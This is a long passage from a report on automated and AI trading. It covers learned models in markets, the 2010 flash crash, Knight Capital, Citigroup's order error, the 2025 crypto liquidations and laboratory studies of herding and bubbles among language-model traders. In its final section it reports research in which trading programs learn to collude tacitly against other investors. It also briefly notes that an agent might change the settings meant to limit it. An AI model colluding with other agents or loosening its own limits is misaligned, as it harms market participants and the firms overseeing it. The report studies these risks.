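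The experiment also helps separate speed from other reasons for keeping agents out of markets. Language models are too slow for high-frequency trading, but an agent has plenty of time to divide a pension fund between shares and bonds. If a bank still leaves that decision to a person, it must have a reason other than speed.

Human traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* were also sceptical, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They know the work well, but their own jobs are at stake, so they presumably want agentic traders to be a long way off.

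### Learned models already trade

The evidence from high-frequency firms looks very different. In a 2022 investigation, the AFM found that several firms it supervised used machine learning on a large scale in their trading algorithms. It sampled high-frequency firms, mostly market makers and firms that exploit small price differences, and warns that they do not represent the whole industry. Although the investigation is also four years old, it is better evidence on this point than the British surveys, because the AFM asked specifically about trading algorithms and then interviewed the firms' experts about their answers.

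Those interviews also showed that answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. A firm might say no when asked whether it uses machine learning in its trading, but yes when asked whether its algorithms take a price or a volatility estimate from a learned model. The first answer may be sincere, since the learned model supplies a number and a separate program does the trading. But a survey with only the first question will miss many of the learned models that influence orders.

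In June 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's homeland security committee reported that hedge funds used different terms for their AI systems and had no uniform requirements for when a person should review a trading decision. Two funds could therefore both promise "human oversight" when a manager approves each trade at one and looks at a weekly summary at the other.

FMSB's February 2026 review suggests that trading firms still divide work between learned forecasts and hand-written rules, as the AFM found. This could involve a large amount of trading, because high-frequency firms accounted for a large share of the European trading that ESMA sampled in 2013, but that share does not show how much of the trading used learned models.

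### Why a narrow program gets more freedom than an agent

Trading firms have much more to gain from removing human approval in market making than in monthly portfolio decisions. A market-making program that sends 100,000 orders a day would be useless if a person had to approve each one. At five seconds an order, the approvals would take 139 hours, or the full working day of about 17 people, and every price would be out of date before anyone approved it. For a monthly portfolio decision, an hour of a manager's time costs almost nothing compared with the money at stake.

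Firms can also estimate roughly the most that the narrow program can lose. Suppose the learned model in a market-making program breaks and predicts a rise every time. If a hand-written limit stops the program from holding more than 2,000 shares at €10 each, the firm can have at most €20,000 invested, and a 5% fall would cost it at most €1,000. A manager can work this out before the program sends its first order, without understanding the model. The calculation assumes that the limit works and that the program can only send, change or cancel orders.

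An agent may be able to do far more. If it can search the web, write code, send messages and use other software, nobody can list all its possible actions or estimate what the worst would cost. It might even change the setting meant to limit it. A firm can take those abilities away, as Citadel does in part by confining its agents, but each restriction also makes the agent less useful. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have illustrated how hard agents are to control.

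A fast program also builds a track record sooner. Suppose a model correctly predicts the direction of the price 55% of the time. Distinguishing this from chance with reasonable confidence takes about 400 independent predictions, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. A market-making program can make 400 predictions in minutes, although in practice it needs more because predictions made close together are not independent. An agent that makes one decision a month would need 33 years, and its developers would have replaced the underlying model many times by then.

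This explanation is partly an inference from how the two kinds of system work. The executives at the October conference talked about security and the quality of human judgement, and said little about statistics. But the explanation does account for why firms give a learned model a great deal of freedom over when a small, familiar action happens and very little over which actions are possible.

Some cases fall in between, such as the reinforcement learning in FMSB's currency example, which chooses actions but stays inside the dealer's ordinary limits. An agent could work under the same limits. If a firm let an agent choose only among three approved execution algorithms, the agent would be about as easy to contain as a conventional program, and there would be little reason to make a person approve each choice. It would presumably belong in the British survey's category of agents that act within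 fixed rules.

An agent can also have more influence than its formal permissions suggest. Greg Bond, chief investment officer of the hedge fund manager Man Group, warned at the same conference of "cognitive surrender", in which employees come to rely too heavily on AI output. An agent would still count as decision support in the survey even if a portfolio manager approved everything it recommended.

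### Reliance on outside suppliers

A firm can keep AI out of its trading decisions and still depend on AI it did not build. Outside suppliers provided 17% of the AI use cases in the 2022 survey, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among the systems firms rated most important, the share from outside suppliers rose faster, from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. Three companies accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with cloud and computing providers.

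Firms know much less about outside AI systems than about their own. Only 24% said they understood the outside systems in depth, according to Phoenix, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety. Among respondents, 34% named limited transparency as a major obstacle to using outside AI. In 2024, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and the survey attributed this largely to outside models. The 24% and 46% figures come from different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether understanding has improved.

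A trading firm can build a fast forecasting model itself, such as a network of 7,000 parameters, test it, and keep it unchanged until the next planned update. If the firm rents a large language model, the supplier may change it after the firm has tested it.

The more immediate risk to trading may come from the software that supports it. In 2024, outside suppliers provided 64% of the AI use cases in risk and compliance, the second-highest share of any business area. A human trader may make every decision and still rely on a supplier's estimate of how much the firm could lose. Phoenix describes how a faulty update from one supplier could make the trading systems of several firms miscalculate risk at the same time. The firms' rules that a person must make the decision would offer little protection, because those people would all be relying on the same wrong estimate.

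Regular checks could catch such an error, but they are less common than written rules. Of the firms that completed the 2026 questionnaire, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

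## How automated trading has caused sudden crashes

On most days, fast trading programs make trading cheaper for everyone else. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 switch to publishing new quotes automatically, which made algorithmic trading easier. The exchange made the switch for some shares earlier than for others, so the researchers could compare the two groups. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly in the shares of large companies. If the spread on a share fell from two cents to one, buying 300 shares and selling them again would cost €3 instead of €6.

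Fast traders also help prices to adjust sooner. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that fast traders on Nasdaq tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. This comes partly at the expense of slower traders. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every trade over four days in May 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. On the first three days, the most active fast traders made 34% of the purchases that accepted a seller's price. They made 58% of the last 100 such purchases before the lowest selling price rose, and only 15% of the first 100 afterwards. They were apparently buying from market makers whose prices were about to go out of date.

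The benefits are less dependable when markets are under stress. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that fast traders usually supplied liquidity when a single share made an extreme move, but took more than they supplied when several shares did so at once. One reason is that a market maker that already holds shares will pay less for more of them when volatility rises, as in the formula described earlier. Real firms can also stop quoting, and in the E-mini nobody was obliged to keep offering to buy.

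### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC, which regulates share markets, and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets, reconstructed the day in a joint report released on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces the report's executive summary.

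Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and the value of unfilled E-mini buy orders had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The *New York Times*, which the blog post quotes, identified the group as Waddell & Reed.

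The group used an execution algorithm set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The order was completed in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same group had needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time.

| New York time | What happened in the E-mini |
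|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts. Fast traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs buy the contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
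| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the plunge. |

Arbitrageurs, who exploit price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares or funds. This spread the fall from futures to the stock market within minutes.

The pause came from an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades. Some investors leave stop orders, which become active once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. The rule halted trading if a chain of these orders was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly 0.6%. During the five seconds, traders could add, change or cancel orders but could not trade. Trading then reopened with an auction,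 as it did each morning. By then, more buyers had arrived and some of the selling pressure had eased.

### Why the selling program sped up

The program was designed to sell more when trading was heavy, on the assumption that a busier market could absorb more sales. That is often reasonable, but fast traders were buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds. For example, if 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If resale among fast traders doubles the volume to 200,000, it sells 18,000, even though no additional investors want to own contracts. If long-term buyers want 20,000 contracts in either case, the program's sales rise from 45% of their demand to 90%.

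The program's own sales add to the volume too. Let B be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute, S the number the program sells, and k the number of times each of those contracts changes hands, counting the program's own sale. If all the reselling happens within the minute, then:

Next S = 0.09 × (B + kS)

When 0.09k is less than 1, sales settle at:

S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09k)

With B at 100,000, the program sells about 9,900 contracts a minute if each one changes hands once, 16,400 if it changes hands five times, and 90,000 if it changes hands ten times. At twelve times, sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The real program sold far less, about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. But the formula shows that a rule that looks cautious, at only 9% of volume, can lead to extreme selling because of how other programs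 trade.

A limit on the number of contracts sold per minute would have broken the loop. A minimum price would have too, although the fund might then have ended the day without the protection it wanted.

### Shares that traded for a cent

A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45, just before the E-mini began to recover. Many market makers had set their systems to stop automatically after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. They wondered whether the price data was wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms came back with wider spreads or smaller orders, and a significant number left the market altogether.

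Each firm had a good reason to stop trading, but together they emptied the order books. Brokers' wholesale dealers, which would normally have filled many small investors' orders themselves, sent most of them to the exchanges instead. In some shares, the only bids left for orders to sell at any price were stub quotes. Market makers posted these token quotes at absurd prices, such as one cent, to meet a duty to quote without really trading. Stub quotes also caused some purchases to go through at $100,000 a share.

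More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 stocks and funds, took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled these trades that evening. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### The dispute over the main cause

The mutual fund's program is unlikely to have caused the whole crash by itself, and the shortage of buyers before the pause also mattered. After the pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in under six minutes, or about 7,000 a minute. That was more than twice its earlier pace, yet prices were rising rapidly, so a large seller was not enough to make the market fall.

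Kirilenko and colleagues measured that shortage from the trading records of more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 of them as high-frequency traders, based on their behaviour over the previous three days, and found that this group never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers held at most 1,500. Meanwhile, long-term sellers were selling about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted. Other traders bought most of the excess. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs, who could buy more because they were selling shares at the same time.

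The study also found that the link between fast traders' holdings and price changes was much the same during the fall as on ordinary days. An earlier version, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. These findings are compatible because a firm that always sells within minutes of buying does little harm when other buyers are waiting, but adds to a fall when they are not.

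The study and the regulators' report are not independent, though. The report drew partly on the study's first draft, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Others proposed different explanations. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would have put less pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the fund's orders were to sell immediately at the best available price. They also suggested that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and a large share fund may have broken down, which would have removed one source of buyers. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

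In April 2015, American authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in west London, had also contributed to the crash. They charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to mislead other traders. His program kept large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they were very unlikely to trade. According to the CFTC, it kept nearly $200 million of these orders in the E-mini for more than two hours before the crash.

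Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not establish that he caused the crash. He had used the same technique on other days without a crash, and the mutual fund's real sale was about twenty times as large as his false orders. The most defensible account is that he made a fragile market somewhat weaker. The large sale then met too few buyers, and the fast traders' reselling sped up the crash.

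### Knight Capital's old code

A single firm can also lose control of its program while the rest of the market works normally. This happened to Knight Capital, an American broker and market maker, on 1 August 2012.

Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send out ten orders of 100 and then stop. According to the SEC, the router still contained an old function that Knight no longer meant to use. Knight made a mistake when it installed new code in late July, and some orders set off the old function. The function could not detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending smaller ones to exchanges.

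Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains in its summary of the SEC's case that the old code had survived on one of Knight's eight servers. Before the market opened, the system sent emails that would have revealed the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody reviewed them in time. Knight's risk monitor was not connected to the system that sent orders, so it could not stop orders when the firm passed its own financial limits.

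While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

The technical staff were working on the fault while this happened, but they did not know which code was causing it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which triggered the old function there too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses sooner than trying to repair it.

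### Citigroup's mistyped order

Citigroup's case began with a human error. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell a group of shares worth $58 million. According to The Trade's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, the trader typed the value into the field for the number of units, which created an order to sell 349 different shares worth $444 billion. The order was about 7,700 times the intended size, which implies that each unit was worth about $7,700.

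A warning appeared on the screen, but the trader could override it without scrolling down to read everything in it, as The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error* reports. The bank's automatic controls then blocked part of the order. The FCA gives the amounts at each stage:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | $58 million |
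| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by the bank's controls | $255 billion |
| Sent to an execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The controls blocked 57% of the order, but the part that got through was still more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The controls did not include a hard block, a limit that rejects the whole order and that nobody can override. The FCA found that such a block would have kept the entire order out of the market, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024).

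The Stockholm share index dropped for about five minutes. Fortune (2024) reports that the error pushed major European indices down by more than 4%, went unnoticed for 15 minutes and cost the bank $48 million. The damage could have been far worse, but unlike the mutual fund's program in 2010, the algorithm was designed to limit its speed by spreading its sales over the rest of the day. As a result, it had sold less than 1% of its $189 billion when the trader stopped it.

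The algorithm handled the order as intended, but the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks in Britain, treated the case as a failure of automated trading as well as a typing error. Its *Final Notice* (2024) lists a breach of the PRA's rule on controls for algorithmic trading.

### The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025

The best-documented recent case happened in cryptocurrency markets on 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14%, from $122,574 to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* reports that exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions across at least 1.6 million accounts in about a day.

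Most of the trading involved was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a currency and never expire. Traders can make large bets with small deposits. A trader who deposits $1,000 might hold a $10,000 position, and a 10% price fall would then wipe out the deposit. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes liquidation, the exchanges' main protection. If the exchange requires at least $500 to remain in the account, its program sells the position once the price has fallen 5%. The sale pushes the price down further, which may take another trader's account below its own limit.

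The size of such a chain depends on how many further liquidations each one causes. If the average is n, and n is below 1, one initial liquidation leads to this many in total:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

If each liquidation triggers an average of 0.5 more, the total is double the original number. An average of 0.9 makes it ten times the original, and at 1 or above the chain has no natural end. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) measured this process for the October 2025 crash and describes it as "subcritical", meaning that the average was below 1. If that is right, liquidations made the fall larger but could not have kept it going without other selling. The study could measure only this crash directly because its detailed trading records begin in May 2025.

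The exchange Hyperliquid also had to use a last resort called auto-deleveraging. If the market has too few buyers, the exchange may be unable to sell a losing position for enough to cover what the trader owes. It then closes the profitable positions of traders who bet the other way. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the positions closed this way on Hyperliquid at about $2.05 billion, concentrated in five minutes.

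According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), the event left $304.5 million of losses for other traders to cover, but the exchange's automatic rule took $704.6 million of the profits of traders who had gained, including those who had correctly predicted the fall. That is about 2.3 times the shortfall, although the paper puts the excess at eight times.

Some smaller currencies had crashes similar to the one-cent share trades of 2010. CoinShares found that the token ATOM briefly fell from $4 to $0.001 on Binance, the largest exchange. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) notes that cryptocurrency markets also lacked the automatic trading halts of stock exchanges. There was therefore no pause, like the five-second one in Chicago, to give buyers time to return.

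The evidence is good for the liquidations on Hyperliquid, which publishes its trades, but weaker for the market as a whole. Binance no longer publishes a record of each liquidation, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), so researchers have to infer much of what happened there from other figures. SKrypto lists a deliberate attack, a system failure, excessive borrowing and unregulated market makers among the disputed causes. Prices began to fall because of the tariff announcement, but the liquidation programs are at least partly why they fell so far.

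### Disputed cases from 2026

Chinese technology shares fell and rebounded sharply in July 2026, and many investors blamed quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose their trades. On 13 July, 187 shares fell by the maximum that Chinese exchanges allow in one day. Huxiu's *跌停潮之后* ("After the wave of limit-down falls", 2026) argues that these funds amplified the fall but did not start it. Many of them used similar signals and risk limits, so they sold at the same time, and price changes that would have taken weeks happened in a few days. The article also argues that in calm markets these funds supply more liquidity than they use.

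Chinese funds are unlikely to have caused the whole decline, because by 21 July the main South Korean share index had fallen 26% from its peak and an American index of chip companies had fallen 16%. Testing whether the funds amplified the decline would require records of who sold and when, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for 2010.

In India, the main question is whether traders moved prices on purpose. On 13 August 2026, the Sensex share index jumped 362 points, or almost 0.5%, in about two seconds during a new auction that sets closing prices. The market regulator, SEBI, alleged in an interim order that two firms had used aggressive share orders to move the index and profit from related contracts (IANS, *SEBI flags alleged manipulation in first Closing Auction Session order*, 2026). In October, the head of India's National Stock Exchange blamed algorithms for turmoil in the closing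 auction and told traders to retrain them (Lai, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*, 2026). "Retrain" may refer to machine learning or to rewriting ordinary rules.

### Whether learned models were to blame

The published evidence does not show that a machine-learning model caused any of these crashes. A fixed percentage set the pace of the 2010 sale, and Knight's losses came from old, hand-written code. The Citigroup incident began with a typing error. On cryptocurrency exchanges, a formula compared each account's deposit with a minimum. None of these systems needed machine learning, and none was an AI agent.

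Even so, some of the fast traders in 2010 may have used learned models to forecast prices, and some Chinese quantitative funds probably did in 2026. Trading records cannot settle this, because they show what an account bought and sold but not how its program made the decision. Investigators would also need the firms' code and models.

The crashes are better evidence about how much authority firms give to programs of any kind than about AI, so it is a mistake to cite the 2010 crash as a case of AI going wrong. Knight's router would have been just as dangerous if a neural network had chosen the orders, because the system that sent the orders was not connected to the firm's financial limits. Likewise, a hard block on Citigroup's order would have worked whether a person or an AI agent had typed the wrong number.

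The crashes provide much less evidence about whether learned models are safer or more dangerous than hand-written rules, because they are all failures and there is no matching record of the days when either kind of program steadied the market. In 2010, a learned model might have detected that buy orders were disappearing and slowed its sales. But a model trained on calm days could also have learned that heavy trading means plenty of buyers, which is usually true. It would then have made the same mistake as the 9% rule, and its developers would have found it harder to spot beforehand because no line of code would have contained it.

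## Whether learning traders follow or collude with one another

Trading programs can move a market together without any machine learning, as fast traders did in 2010 when they resold the same futures contracts to one another. Learned models could make such episodes more common or less. The answer depends on why the traders end up doing the same thing, and there are at least three possible reasons:

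| | What happens | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models reacting alike | Traders use the same model, data or risk rule, so the same news leads them to the same trade | Their orders match even when they can't see one another's trades, and match less once they use different models or rules |
| Herding | A trader follows other people's trades instead of its own information | On its own information alone, the trader would have traded differently |
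| Tacit collusion | Traders compete less hard than they could and all earn more, with no agreement or messages | Profits stay above the competitive level and, ideally, the others retaliate when one trader breaks ranks |

Following and collusion are hard to identify in real trading records. If fifty funds sell a share within a minute, they may have copied one another or read the same bad news. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, mention this problem of "spurious herding" as one reason to use a laboratory, where researchers know what information each trader had. Nearly all the evidence on learning traders therefore comes from experiments and simulations.

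### Similar models reacting alike

A market with many traders can set a good price even if each trader is a poor judge, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose 100 traders estimate what a share is worth, and each is typically wrong by €1. If their errors are independent, the average estimate is typically wrong by only 10 cents. If the correlation between any two traders' errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 71 cents, about the same as the average of two independent estimates. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may share their errors.

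Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how far this could go in wealth management, if AI agents built on a few language models invested for millions of clients. The effective number of independent decision-makers is:

N = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of the differences in agents' views that comes from each client's own situation, which Kohli sets at 0.4, and ρ is the share of the models' views that is common to all suppliers, set at 0.48. H measures the concentration of suppliers as the sum of their squared market shares. It was 0.66 for consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one supplier had 80.5% of worldwide use. With these values N is 2.0, however many clients there are. If there were a very large number of small suppliers, H would be close to zero, but N would still be only 3.5 because the models would still have part of their views in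 common.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with language-model traders. The paper traces the traders' correlated failures mainly to assumptions that the models share, and using more models from more suppliers did not address this cause.

In Kohli's simulation, market-wide selling comes from automatic risk rules, and shared opinions mostly don't cause crashes. The simulated market has 20 American shares, with price changes drawn from 33 years of real data. When the agents' views change together, they mainly swap one share for another, which crowds them into particular shares without bringing down the whole market. One risk rule aims for a volatility of 12% a year for a client who normally keeps 60% of the portfolio in shares. If measured volatility rises to 24%, the rule halves the client's shareholding. Thousands of other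 agents measure the same rise and sell on the same day, which raises volatility again.

Kohli compared these agents with an older kind of automated adviser that held identical views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The worst 1% of five-day falls caused by the advisers' own trading were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the always-active agents. Adding suppliers changed the size of these falls by just 0.2%, while varying the risk rules, spreading out the trades and limiting the agents' joint selling cut it by 63%. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

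This simulation used equations rather than language models to make the agents' decisions. Kohli assumed that some agents would follow volatility targets and others would halve their holdings after a 15% loss. If real services leave out such rules, much of the effect disappears. But the result fits the crashes of 2010 and 2025, in which simple selling rules did a lot of damage.

### Herding in a laboratory market

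Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals traded an imaginary asset. They gave language models nearly the same instructions and compared the models' decisions with the professionals'.

The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Participants trade one at a time. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and then buys, sells or does nothing. The price starts at 50. If the first participant has a good signal, their expected value for the asset is 70, so they should buy. The market maker understands this and raises the price to 70. If the second participant then has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out. Their expected value is 50, so they should sell at 70. In this version, following one's own signal is always best.

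The second version makes herding profitable. There is only a 15% chance that an event has changed the asset's value from 50. The market maker doesn't know whether one has, so it treats most trades as probably random and adjusts the price slowly. A participant with a signal knows that an event has happened and that the earlier trades were probably informed. After two purchases, the experiment's formula puts the price at about 58. But the asset is now worth about 69 even to a participant with a bad signal, who should therefore ignore the signal and buy.

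The ranges below cover the different versions of the experiment. An information cascade occurs when a participant would make the same trade whatever its own signal was.

| | Language models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Joined an information cascade | 0–9% | About 20% |

These figures come from the September 2025 version of the study, which averaged four models. A July draft by Hansen and Lee used three models and gave 56–92% and 0–5%, which some accounts may still cite. In both versions, the few models that ignored their signals usually traded against the crowd.

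Hansen and Lee call it "rational" to follow one's own signal, but in the second version of the experiment this sometimes loses money. The models relied too heavily on their signals and missed information they could have inferred from earlier trades. When the researchers added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd in some of the cases where this was profitable, though still reluctantly. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so in practice they may follow the crowd more readily than the models did at first.

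Herding can destabilise a market even when it is profitable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that herding raises the risk of extreme losses whether or not following the crowd was a sensible choice, because more traders lose money at the same time.

The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. They did about as well when green stood for a good signal and red for a bad one, but when the researchers swapped the colours, very few responses were rational. In the July draft, neither larger payoffs nor instructions to act as a professional trader made much difference.

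The experiment did not test the danger that Kohli studied, that of similar models reacting alike. Each participant received its own signal, but a thousand copies of one model reading the same news story would in effect share a single signal. If they all followed a signal to sell, they would sell together, and each would still count as rational under the experiment's scoring. A low rate of herding therefore does not rule out this danger. The four models were also old by late 2026, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current agents behave.

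### Bubbles among language models

In the Federal Reserve experiment, a fixed formula set the price. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, let the models' own expectations drive it. They tested 15 language models in a market with six agents and 50 rounds, based on an earlier experiment with people. In each round, every agent forecasts the next price, and the current price is:

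Price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest on cash. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1. Optimistic forecasts therefore almost come true, although interest gradually pulls the price back down. The agents earn more for accurate forecasts and can't see each other's forecasts.

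The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds. When all six agents used the same model, the results were:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubbles in every run | o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| Bubbles in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| No bubbles, but biased forecasts or unstable prices | Seven models, including GPT-4.1 |
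| Price at or very close to 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash |

Groups of people had produced bubbles in five of six markets. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model needs some skill to cause a bubble, because it has to spot a trend and project it forward. They think a more capable model works out the value of 60 and stays at that price.

Mixed markets were much less predictable, so that result would be reassuring only if every trader used a capable model. When the researchers put six different models together, only two of which had formed bubbles on their own, bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm. They could grow so large only because the other models changed their behaviour. The price went well above 650, which is roughly the most it could have reached if the two capable models in the group had kept forecasting 60.

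In a further test, one capable model joined five Qwen3-14B agents. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash each began by forecasting 60, but switched to following the trend when forecasting 60 earned them less than they could have made. Gemini-3-Flash did this by predicting what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points a round, against 388 for the Qwen agents around it, and made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini switched more cautiously, earned 320 and dampened the swings.

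The mixed markets became unstable because the agents learned from the price that other traders were following a trend and benefited from joining in, not because every agent used the same model. This isn't herding in the strict sense, since the agents had no private information to ignore. A regulator that required firms to use different models would not prevent this behaviour and might even encourage it. It is unclear how often it would happen in a real market, because real traders can bet against an overpriced share, whereas these agents could only submit forecasts.

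### How trading programs can learn to collude

Informed traders have a reason to hold back, because each purchase pushes the price towards the share's true value and leaves less profit for the next one. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth €1.20 more than its current price. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by 10 cents and, to keep things simple, both pay the final price. The first speculator's profit is then:

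| | Second buys 300 | Second buys 400 |
|---|---|---|
| First buys 300 | €180 | €150 |
| First buys 400 | €200 | €160 |

Each speculator earns more by buying 400, whatever the other does, so competition leads both to buy 400 and earn €160 each. If both held back, they would earn €180 each, but either would be tempted to cheat by buying 400.

Human speculators might solve this problem with a secret agreement. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether programs could solve it without one. Their simulated market repeats these steps:

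1. The simulator draws the asset's value at random and tells only the speculators.
2. Each speculator chooses how much to buy or sell without seeing the others' orders.
3. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, add a random order.
4. A market maker sees the total, but not who ordered what, and sets the price. Other investors ignore news about the asset and simply buy when it costs less than its usual value.
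5. Each speculator earns the difference between the asset's value and its price on every unit it bought, and updates its estimates.

The speculators use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier for selling a large order. They start by choosing many orders at random and gradually rely more on the ones with the highest estimated profit. They can't communicate, aren't instructed to cooperate, and remember nothing from before the previous period. Even so, they earned profits above the competitive level in a wide range of markets, and they did this in two different ways.

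The first route is **punishment**, which requires the speculators to detect cheating from the price. If both speculators in the example buy 300 shares, the price rises by 60 cents. A rise of 70 cents suggests that one of them bought more, and both then switch to buying 400. Compared with holding back, the cheat gains €20 once and then loses €20 in every later round. Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned this kind of strategy when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored the news. The strategy fails when there is a lot of noise trading, because a rise of 70 cents could easily be due to chance.

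**Biased learning.** The second route works in noisy markets and involves no threats. Suppose a program estimates that buying 400 shares earns €160 and buying 300 earns €150. In one unlucky round, noise traders also buy 500 shares, and the program loses €40 on its 400. If it corrects its estimate by a tenth of the difference, as in the earlier example, the estimate falls by €20 to €140. The program then switches to buying 300, so it gets no new results for 400 that could correct the low estimate. A lucky round has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps buying 400 and ordinary results bring the raised estimate back down. Large orders have more variable profits, so programs are more likely to abandon them in this way. If both programs do so, each buys 300 and earns €180, even though either could now make €200 by buying more.

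Dou and colleagues call the second route "artificial stupidity". More noise trading weakens the first route by making punishment harder, but it strengthens the bias behind the second. Other investors lose out in both cases. The speculators' restraint also makes prices less informative. In the example, the share rises by 60 cents instead of 80 when it should rise by €1.20.

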